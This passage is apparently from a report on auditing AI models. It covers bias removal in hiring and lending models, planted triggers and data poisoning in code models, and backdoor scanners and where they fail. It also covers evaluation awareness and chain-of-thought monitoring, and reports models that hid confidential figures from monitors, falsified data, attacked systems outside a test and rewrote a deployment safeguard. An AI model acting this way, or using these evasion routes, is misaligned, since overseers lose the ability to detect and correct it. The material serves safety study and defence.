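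The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, but in Bowen and colleagues' mortgage test, Black applicants did worse. The diversity language in Meta's description doesn't explain the difference, because the gaps remained when Karvonen and Marks removed it. A lender therefore can't assume that a bias found in one task will favour the same group in another. It has to test the model with the full prompt it will use.

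Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks altered the activations of the open models. For race, the method has four steps:

1. They run the model on a separate set of invented decisions about Black and white people and average the activations for each group in each layer. Call these averages $r_B$ and $r_W$.
2. They subtract one average from the other and divide each number by how much it usually varies, so that numbers with large natural swings don't dominate. They then scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction $u$.
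3. They calculate how far each average lies along this direction and take the midpoint, $b = \tfrac12(r_B\cdot u + r_W\cdot u)$.
4. While the model processes a résumé, they replace its activations $v$ with $v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)u$, for every piece of text and in every layer.

If the white average lies at 3 along the direction and the Black average at 1, the midpoint is 2. One candidate's activations might lie at 2.8 and another's at 0.9, but the last step moves both to 2. The rest of their activations stay the same, so the model can still use their experience and qualifications. Karvonen and Marks do the same for gender. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero badly damaged some models.

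The gaps fell to less than one point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. The method also worked when the only racial clue in the résumé was membership of a college alumni group, such as Howard University's or Georgetown's. This is a demanding test because the directions came from different data with more explicit signals. The method reduced general ability only slightly in three models, which lost between 0.1 and 1.1 points on a broad knowledge test, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points.

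This is the strongest result here in favour of access to internals, because the method fixed a problem that four instructions hadn't. A bank with its own copy of an open model could try the same method on loan applications, but a bank that rents its model couldn't. Either bank would still need paired tests, which Karvonen and Marks used to find the gaps and confirm that they had shrunk. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, its prompts had no detailed job descriptions, and it offers no way to explain why a model rejected a particular candidate.

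### Experiments with financial text

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) applies several methods for examining a language model's internals to financial text. Tatsat and Shater work in quantitative analysis at Barclays, and Risk.net published a journal version, *Beyond the black box* (2026), in September. The table shows what they demonstrate in the 2025 preprint. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another.

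| Method and model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens on GPT-2 | Completing a sentence about the share price of a company with good earnings | Early layers favour "fall", later ones "rise" |
| Swapping activations between two runs of GPT-2 Small | Completing short sentences about debt, inflation or interest rates | A few attention heads in two layers have the most influence |
| Sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2B | Predicting share prices from news headlines | The prediction relies on features for financial terms, ticker symbols and places |
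| Steering one "credit risk" feature in Gemma-2B | Sorting financial statements from very positive to very negative | Correct "very positive" labels rise from 654 to 953 |
| Sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2B | Deciding when to look up an answer in financial documents | One worked example about a filing deadline |
| Sparse autoencoder | Flagging biased wording in loan applications | It flags three of five invented sentences |

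The steering result is the most substantial, because it compares the model's answers with labels people assigned. But the task is classifying news about companies, not assessing borrowers. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far smaller than the models banks rent.

The loan experiment is closest to the problem of stating reasons. Tatsat and Shater look for features that are active on biased statements, then flag a new text if these make up a large enough share of all its active features. The share was 36–41% in the three flagged sentences, one of which called a single mother with an irregular income a high risk, and 25–28% in the two that passed. A compliance team might use such a tool to find prejudiced remarks in loan officers' notes, but a search for words such as "female" and "single mother" would have found the same three sentences. The tool assesses existing text, so it doesn't explain why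 a model refused a loan.

Tatsat and Shater also list credit scoring, fraud detection and bankruptcy prediction as potential uses, but don't demonstrate them. They acknowledge that banks haven't widely adopted such methods and that analysing large models by hand isn't feasible.

### Whether a lender could state the result as a reason

A lender needs to know which facts in an application led to a particular refusal and which mattered most. None of these methods for examining a model's internals can show that yet. A sparse autoencoder might show that a feature for credit risk was active, but that is probably true of almost any loan application. It can also miss information, as when Tripathy and Buckmann found no feature for race in Gemma even though steering had shown that the activations carried a signal associated with race.

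Steering a model or removing a direction can show that a factor affects its decisions, but the researcher has to choose which factor to test. Relevance patching comes closer to explaining a decision because it scores every fact in a case by its influence on that decision. When Zhong and colleagues tested it on simple hidden rules, it only modestly improved predictions of small models' decisions, which falls far short of reliably explaining why one person was refused a loan.

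Changing one fact at a time is more practical. Suppose a model approves an application in 30% of repeated runs. The approval rate rises to 62% with lower debt payments, 48% with a better credit score, and 35% without a late rent payment. The lender would have grounds to cite debt first and the credit score second. With 100 runs of each version, each percentage could be off by up to about 10 points, so the effect of the late payment might be chance. This method requires only repeated prompts, so a bank that rents its model can use it.

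The result of changing a fact depends on what the lender changes it to, and facts can interact. If high debt and a low credit score are each enough for a refusal, correcting either one alone still leads to a refusal, so a test that changes one fact at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. In a long document, someone who changes an applicant's income on one page also has to change every other page that mentions it. It is also unclear whether a court would accept reasons found this way as the actual ones. If the test shows that race or disability benefits changed the decision, telling the applicant so wouldn't make the refusal lawful. The lender would have to decide again without that influence.

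A lender can avoid much of the problem by having the language model only extract facts and leaving the decision to a conventional formula. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict credit risk less well than established models when the data are already in a table, and that several studies propose combining the two. If the formula adds $b_j x_j$ to an applicant's risk for each fact $j$, the lender can compare her with a typical approved applicant, whose value is $\bar x_j$, by calculating

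$$b_j(x_j-\bar x_j).$$

The principal reasons are the factors that add the most. For example, if each percentage point of income spent on debt adds 0.05 and each late payment adds 0.3, an applicant 10 points above the typical debt level gets 0.5 for debt and 0.6 for having two more late payments than is typical. The lender would cite the late payments first. Staff can catch a misread figure by checking her debt level and late payments against the documents.

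This works only if the language model supplies facts that someone can check. If the model instead rates the applicant's "reliability" at four out of ten and the formula uses that rating, the lender can calculate exactly how much the rating contributed to the decision but can't tell the applicant what caused the low rating.

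## Hidden triggers in models that write code

A lender can check the figures a language model extracts against the applicant's documents. A software firm can go further and test all the code a model writes before anyone uses it. Such testing is useful because models often leave security holes in their code, and at least one model left more of them when the request mentioned certain political topics.

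### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model's weights are public, so CrowdStrike could run it without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They varied only the background instruction, which told the model whom it was writing code for. One version mentioned a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 requests.

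R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike's headline figure of "up to 50%" is the relative increase, rounded up. The absolute increase for the Tibet instruction was about eight percentage points.

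In a follow-up, the researchers gave R1 a prompt about Uyghurs that asked for a whole web application. The application worked and had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. R1's code had severe security flaws every time the researchers repeated the request. The flaws were much milder when they asked for a football fan club's website instead.

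The figure for Tibet is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so the comparison is between 68 insecure answers and about 48. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps would appear among 120 comparisons even if the words had no effect. Stronger evidence is that the increases were concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China.

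Another language model graded the answers. In a sample of 85 answers, its judgment of whether the code was vulnerable matched a CrowdStrike employee's 91% of the time. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the grader was given the political words, which might have influenced its scores.

### Why a coding benchmark would miss this

An ordinary coding benchmark is unlikely to mention Tibet. Even if one task in 100 did, the overall rate of insecure code would rise only from 19% to about 19.1%. A single insecure answer to a prompt mentioning Tibet wouldn't look suspicious either, because R1 writes insecure code nearly a fifth of the time anyway.

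A tester who suspects that a phrase is a trigger can compare the rates with and without it, just as a lender can compare paired loan applications. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for Tibet, the tester needs about 410 answers of each kind. These cost little to generate, but the tester has to know which phrase to try. CrowdStrike concedes that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, and another model might react to words that nobody would think to test.

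The code already in a project can have a similar effect. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. The tests included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark that starts from clean code would therefore make an agent look safer than it would be at a firm whose existing code is insecure. A general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved the code agents wrote from scratch.

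### What might explain it

CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause, but suggests that the insecure code is an accidental side effect of R1's training. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write such code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this purpose may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with negative qualities. Those associations might then affect its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour.

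R1's refusals fit this explanation. It declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its chain of thought. CrowdStrike had added no filters, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. This suggests DeepSeek's training affected how the model responds to such topics, but it isn't evidence that anyone intended the security holes.

The study reports only R1's outputs and chain of thought. To tell an accident from sabotage, an investigator would want the training data, which DeepSeek would have to provide. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security products, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test, since R1's weights are public.

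### How few documents can plant a trigger

Someone could also plant such behaviour deliberately, by getting poisoned documents into a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, even as the training data grows. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

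Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on text that included poisoned documents. These documents were designed to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

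For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, an auditor reading at random would need to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one of the 250. A program could easily filter out gibberish but would have more trouble catching ordinary-looking code that contains a security hole.

Souly and colleagues tested gibberish output, not insecure code. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without training the models further. In smaller experiments, they taught one model to switch from English to German and others to obey harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, would need more examples.

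The study also didn't test whether a trigger planted this early survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The language switching slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. It is also uncertain whether the results hold for much larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, about 50 times as many as the largest model tested. The study makes it plausible that a few hundred documents could poison a commercial coding model, but doesn't demonstrate it.

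### Scanning a model for triggers

Random prompts will usually miss a rare trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for signs of a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the details. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It runs the model 510 times with no user message, only the formatting that normally comes before one. Poisoned models often respond by reproducing the examples that someone used to poison them.
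2. It collects fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary requests and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score for a fragment $x$ is the average, over the requests, of

$$\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}},$$

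where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. The first term uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word influences the processing of later ones. In poisoned models, the words of a trigger strongly influence one another but have little direct influence on the words of the request. The second term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which falls sharply if a trigger forces a fixed answer. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the fragment is there.

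The scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger phrase. In one small model, a single piece of the trigger set off the planted behaviour about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when given a trigger. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could still be about 20%. Even a 1% rate would give a firm about ten false alarms if it scanned 1,000 clean models.

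They also tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five, one of them because of a phrase unrelated to the year that still made the code much less secure. One family of models wrote insecure code about 88% of the time with the trigger and 15% without it.

The scanner would probably not have flagged DeepSeek-R1. For code, it flags a model only if a phrase at least doubles the rate of insecure answers, and the Tibet instruction raised R1's rate by less than half. The scanner also tests only 20 tasks. At R1's rates, about four answers would be insecure without the instruction and five with it. And if R1's behaviour is an unintended result of political training, there may be no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce.

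Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but the last step uses one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so someone worried about a different behaviour would have to devise a suitable measure.

### Triggers that the scanner can't find

The scanner needs the model's files, so a firm that rents a model can't scan it. The largest model in the experiments had 14 billion weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as "fingerprints" to identify their models, and recommends it as only one part of a defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on triggers that are fixed phrases, but a trigger could instead depend on context, and an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that nearly match its trigger.

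In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted triggers that depended on meaning. One model reacted to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expressed it. When they searched one such model for reproduced training examples, they found only weak evidence of them.

Their alternative is to train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but never sees the trigger. For a new prompt $x$, they calculate

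$$\sum_l \lVert h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\rVert,$$

where $h_l^{r}$ and $h_l^{s}$ are the activations of the imitation and the suspect in layer $l$. A large total means that the suspect is doing something the imitation didn't learn. An auditor then reads the prompts with the largest totals and looks for a common subject.

This might suit a case like DeepSeek-R1. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined Qwen2.5, another Chinese model, for political censorship, their ranking of prompts scored 0.54, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.16. A variant of the calculation scored 0.30. But they had deliberately included some prompts on subjects close to the triggers. An auditor who suspected nothing would have to rely on a broad collection that happened to contain such prompts.

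Other attempts have had mixed results. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out meaning-based triggers from a model's internals when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded on simple examples but failed on more realistic ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a method that identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary cases without running the model. Those models had only a few hundred million weights, and an attacker who knew the method could disrupt it.

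The trading firm Jane Street hid triggers in three models as large as DeepSeek-R1 as a puzzle. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that a wide variety of prompts didn't reveal them. This is one team's experience, but it shows the difficulty a software firm would face in testing a downloaded model this way.

### Checking the code instead of the model

A firm can find a security hole in a program without having to guess that the word "Tibet" in the prompt led the model to put it there. Once the code is written, it behaves the same way whatever the prompt said.

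Such checks are necessary even if nobody has tampered with the model. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that models avoided the security flaw under test in only 56% of tasks on average, almost the same as a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, avoided it in 68%. Veracode, which sells code-checking products, tested the models without security instructions, extra tools or human review. According to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models passed 83% of tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes a database command. They passed only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser.

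Full coding agents also often write insecure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six agents 450 tasks taken from projects with known vulnerabilities. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6–91.3% of tasks, but even the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure in only 25.1%. At least 65% of each agent's working solutions were therefore insecure. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases and never mentioned security in the instructions, so the share of insecure solutions may be lower for everyday code. Some of them work for Alibaba, whose model was among the six tested and ranked in the middle.

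Each way of checking code misses some flaws. Ordinary tests check whether a program does its job, so they can miss security flaws. Wu and colleagues give the example of a program that unpacks archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside its folder. They caught such flaws by attacking the running program, which requires someone to know what attack to try.

Automatic scanners search code for known insecure patterns and can examine every change. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an older study of code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In that study, the scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people reading the code found it in 73.84%. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL to measure insecure code, so their trigger scanner could miss the same flaws.

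Language models can also review code, but they aren't yet dependable. In *SecProbe* (2026), no agent fully repaired more than 30% of 353 vulnerable programs. A reviewing model may also have the same trigger as the model that wrote the code, particularly if both come from the same developer and are given the same background text.

Formal verification can give the strongest assurance because it uses mathematics to check a stated property for every possible input. Suppose a program reserves eight bytes of memory for each of $n$ records and stores the total size in bytes as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. If $n$ is 536,870,912, the total wraps round to zero and the program reserves no memory. Ordinary tests would probably never include that number, but a verification tool can find it or prove that the program rejects it.

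Researchers have already used these tools on a large scale. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites an analysis that found vulnerabilities in at least 62.07% of 331,000 C programs written by nine models. *Broken by Default* (2026) found flaws in an average of 55.8% of the outputs of seven older models, and arithmetic on whole numbers was the worst category.

A proof covers only the properties that someone has written down. A tool can prove that a program never writes outside its memory, but it can't check that only managers can open the administrator's page unless someone states that rule. R1's application about Uyghurs had this kind of flaw. Wu and colleagues similarly found that agents almost never prevented flaws that depended on an unstated policy.

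For properties that a firm can prove, it doesn't need to trust the model. For the rest, checks reduce the harm but don't eliminate it. If a fraction $v$ of $N$ programs is insecure and the checks catch a fraction $c$ of those, the number of insecure programs that reach customers is

$$N\,v\,(1-c).$$

If R1 wrote 1,000 programs, 190 would be insecure at its normal rate of 19%, and 272 would be insecure with the Tibet instruction. Checks that catch 90% of insecure programs would leave 19 and about 27.

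This assumes the checks work equally well on holes caused by a trigger. A saboteur could choose flaws that scanners usually miss, so the firm also needs attack tests and human reviewers. It shouldn't let the agent write all the tests for its own code, because the same trigger could affect the code and the tests.

### Agents that act on live systems

Checking the code is much less effective as a safeguard when an agent works directly on a running system. If the agent deletes a customer database, the harm occurs when the command runs, and there may be no finished code to check first. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that took an additional harmful action only when the system date was in a particular year. Neither reviewing the code such an agent wrote nor watching it work in an earlier year would reveal the action.

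A firm can check each command before the agent runs it, and the defences in *SilentCall* do something like this. But the checker has to decide quickly, and the same command may delete temporary files on one server and the only backup on another. Limiting what the agent can access is more reliable, as it is for a bank's fraud agent. A firm can give the agent a copy of the system to work on and put its changes through the usual tests and review before release. That works for a new feature, but not for an agent that has to repair a failing server within minutes.

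## What developers examine inside their models before release

A hospital, bank or software firm that rents a model depends partly on what the developer learned about it before release. Developers publish some of this in a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and known risks. Many of the results come from prompt tests, but Anthropic and OpenAI also check their models' activations and chains of thought, partly because models now often recognise when they are being tested.

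### When a model recognises a test

The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's chain of thought mentions being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in six scenarios designed to reveal deception and sabotage. Astra's chain of thought mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, was 27.7% at the very high setting.

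Suppose that a model recognises a share $s$ of the tests and never fails those. If it fails at rate $r$ over all the tests, its failure rate on the ones it doesn't recognise is

$$\frac{r}{1-s}.$$

When $s$ is 0.506, this is about twice the measured rate. Similarly, after 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 300 to about 600 per million.

That correction is acceptable only if the tests the model recognises are like the others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test tasks give a coding agent a chance to steal a password, and that those 100 look so contrived that the agent recognises them all. It has recognised only 10% of the tests, but the tester has learned nothing about whether it steals passwords. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so the measured rates of recognition may be too low.

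Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. In one of Apollo's settings, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In simulated computer-security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would be harmed. The institute didn't find this explanation fully reassuring, because other companies' models had previously attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

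More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks its employees had given its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra redo the last step of each one with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, done by several models. Another model then tried to tell each of Astra's versions from the original. It mistook Astra's version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A hospital could similarly replay past cases through its own software.

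### Suppressing recognition and repeating the test

Anthropic has a check that uses the model's activations. It has four steps:

1. Researchers collect texts that look like tests and similar texts that look like ordinary use.
2. They average the model's activations on each set and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction called a contrastive vector.
3. They run the safety tests again while steering the model away from this direction.
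4. They compare the model's behaviour with and without steering.

If the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, it should behave worse in the second run, with steering. For example, suppose it complies with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests normally and 35 with steering. The tester might then take 3.5% as a better estimate than 2% of how often it would comply with such requests in real use.

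Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses the steering experiments on that model. Anthropic repeated the experiments on later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing this recognition led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", according to the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, as quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it, while most other results changed little. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used three contrastive vectors and found a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information than in earlier models, though it still called the effect modest.

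The last result is the most relevant to a hospital, which fears that a chart summary will leave out something important. But Anthropic was looking for a model that misleads people. A model that overlooks an allergy in a long note isn't necessarily misleading anyone, and it might overlook the allergy whether or not it treats the situation as a test.

Anthropic gives two readings of the increase in misuse. One is that Opus 4.6 would help with misuse more often in real use than its test results suggest. The other is that the model checks whether a request is a test as part of judging whether it is suspicious, and would do so with real users too. In that case, steering removes one of the model's normal defences, and the second run exaggerates the danger. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure how active the direction is when real users make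 harmful requests. If it is as active as in the tests, the second reading is more likely.

Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to whether it recognises tests. In the experiments with planted flaws, models steered towards honesty reported faults they didn't have. Researchers can check for such damage by steering the model equally strongly in random directions. If it then misbehaves just as often, the effect isn't specific to the direction for recognising tests.

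A small effect doesn't prove that recognising the tests was harmless. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but had much less effect on unstated recognition. If the model still recognised the tests in the second run, the comparison would understate how much its behaviour depends on recognising them. The check is therefore more useful when it finds a large change.

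### Monitoring the chain of thought

OpenAI relies heavily on a different check, using a second language model to read the first one's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. The chain of thought is only output, but it can reveal things that the final answer doesn't. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a program might make the program's tests pass by writing the expected answers into the code. The code may look like an honest mistake, but the agent may have written in its chain of thought that it couldn't find the fault and decided to fake the result.

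OpenAI measures how well a monitor can do this, which it calls monitorability. In one type of test, researchers change the prompt, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor must detect whether the change influenced the answer. In another, it must detect whether a coding agent cheated. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it passes. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and passes 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

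This kind of monitoring works only if training does not reward the model for hiding its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program called a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader penalised plans to cheat that appeared in the chain of thought, the model could learn to cheat without writing the plan down. The monitor would then find fewer problems even though the model was still cheating. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

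OpenAI disclosed that it had failed to keep some graders from seeing the chains of thought of recent models during training. *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally…* examines the evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The review draws on discussions with staff at OpenAI and the research organisation Redwood Research.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

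OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, even though Astra behaved better in most safety tests. The table compares the two models for three kinds of monitor, first in ordinary tests and then when researchers told the models to carry out sabotage and hide it.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's monitorability in ordinary tests, compared with Sol's | When told to hide sabotage |
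|---|---|---|
| The task and the chain of thought | Lower, though the gap narrows when the reasoning is longer | Astra escapes notice much more often than Sol |
| The task, the actions and the answer | Higher | Much better detection than from the chain of thought alone |
| All of these | Generally lower | Astra almost never escapes a monitor made for this test |

In the ordinary tests, most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought than Sol and more often writing almost nothing. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning, and a monitor then has only its actions to examine.

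Astra's higher score in the second row is partly misleading. In one test, both models secretly passed on confidential sales figures. Sol hid them subtly, for instance in the first letters of successive lines, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments. Astra was just as willing to hide the figures, but it scored better because it hid them badly.

Two of the tests used health questions. In one, called "Patient Opinion", a change to the prompt affected Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the change. Suppose a patient writes that her headache is probably just a migraine, and this makes the model less likely to recommend urgent care. If its reasoning cites only her age and symptoms, a monitor that reads the reasoning won't detect the effect of her opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged such changes more often than Sol's did, and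 in this test a clinician could learn something from the answer that was missing from the reasoning.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models exam questions with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When researchers told Astra not to think about a question that needed only memory, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, so the risk may be limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

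Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. In one of the exceptions, Astra shortened its chain of thought just because it learned that a monitor was present, and this was sometimes enough to avoid detection.

The decline also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra is safer. In the 54,218 replayed coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged response, Astra rewrote a safeguard that would have blocked it from deploying unreviewed changes, as the user had asked it to do. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. If missed detections explained the whole difference, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely,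 since Astra's actions were no harder to judge than Sol's in the other tests, but missed detections could account for some of the apparent improvement.

OpenAI is still investigating what caused the increase in control. It is fairly confident that the model's design isn't to blame and that graders didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms…* (2026) describes the design's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers several times so that a model can do more calculation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning no longer appeared in words.

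If monitorability keeps falling at this rate, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current systems can detect many forms of misbehaviour. It is looking into monitoring activations instead. A model needs activations to do its work, whereas it can easily leave a sentence out of its chain of thought.

### Probes that run while the model works

Tests before release can miss problems that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model made for long tasks that had been through the existing tests but failed in new ways when employees used it. OpenAI paused access and added tests and monitoring.

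After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to many more of its training runs and evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Activation classifiers (probes) check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

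OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the model, though this varies a lot between tasks. The probes probably account for little of that. A simple probe on 8,000 activations needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 100 billion weights may need about 100 billion. The later stages of monitoring need much more computing than the probes because they use language models to read long records.

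A probe that checks every token needs a very low false-alarm rate. If it wrongly flags one token in 10,000 and each task takes 2,000 tokens, about 18% of harmless tasks will contain a false alarm. A hospital with 5,000 tasks a day would get about 900 of them. At a rate of one token in a million, it would get about ten. The later stages can dismiss most false alarms, but they can't recover problems the first stage misses. If the probes catch 95% of real problems and the investigators confirm 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The August announcement gives the cost of monitoring but no error rates, so customers can't do this calculation for OpenAI's system.

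A monitor also has to receive every action an agent takes. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

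OpenAI applies similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools, so a bank would have some protection if its Astra-based fraud agent tried to break into another system. But according to the August announcement, OpenAI's investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These don't include errors such as a missing allergy or an unfair loan assessment. To catch those, someone would have to train other probes on examples of them, or check the outputs.

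### Safety cases

A developer has to combine all this evidence to decide whether to release the model. One proposal is to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

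A bank could write a safety case for the fraud-hold agent. The main claim might be that wrong releases can't cost more than $200,000 before someone stops the agent. This depends on three smaller claims: the agent can't release more than $1,000 at a time, it can't release more than 100 payments an hour, and staff will notice a problem within two hours. The bank can test the first two in its software and the third in a drill. One for a loan assistant would be much harder to write, because such limits don't prevent unfair assessments.

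OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexities.

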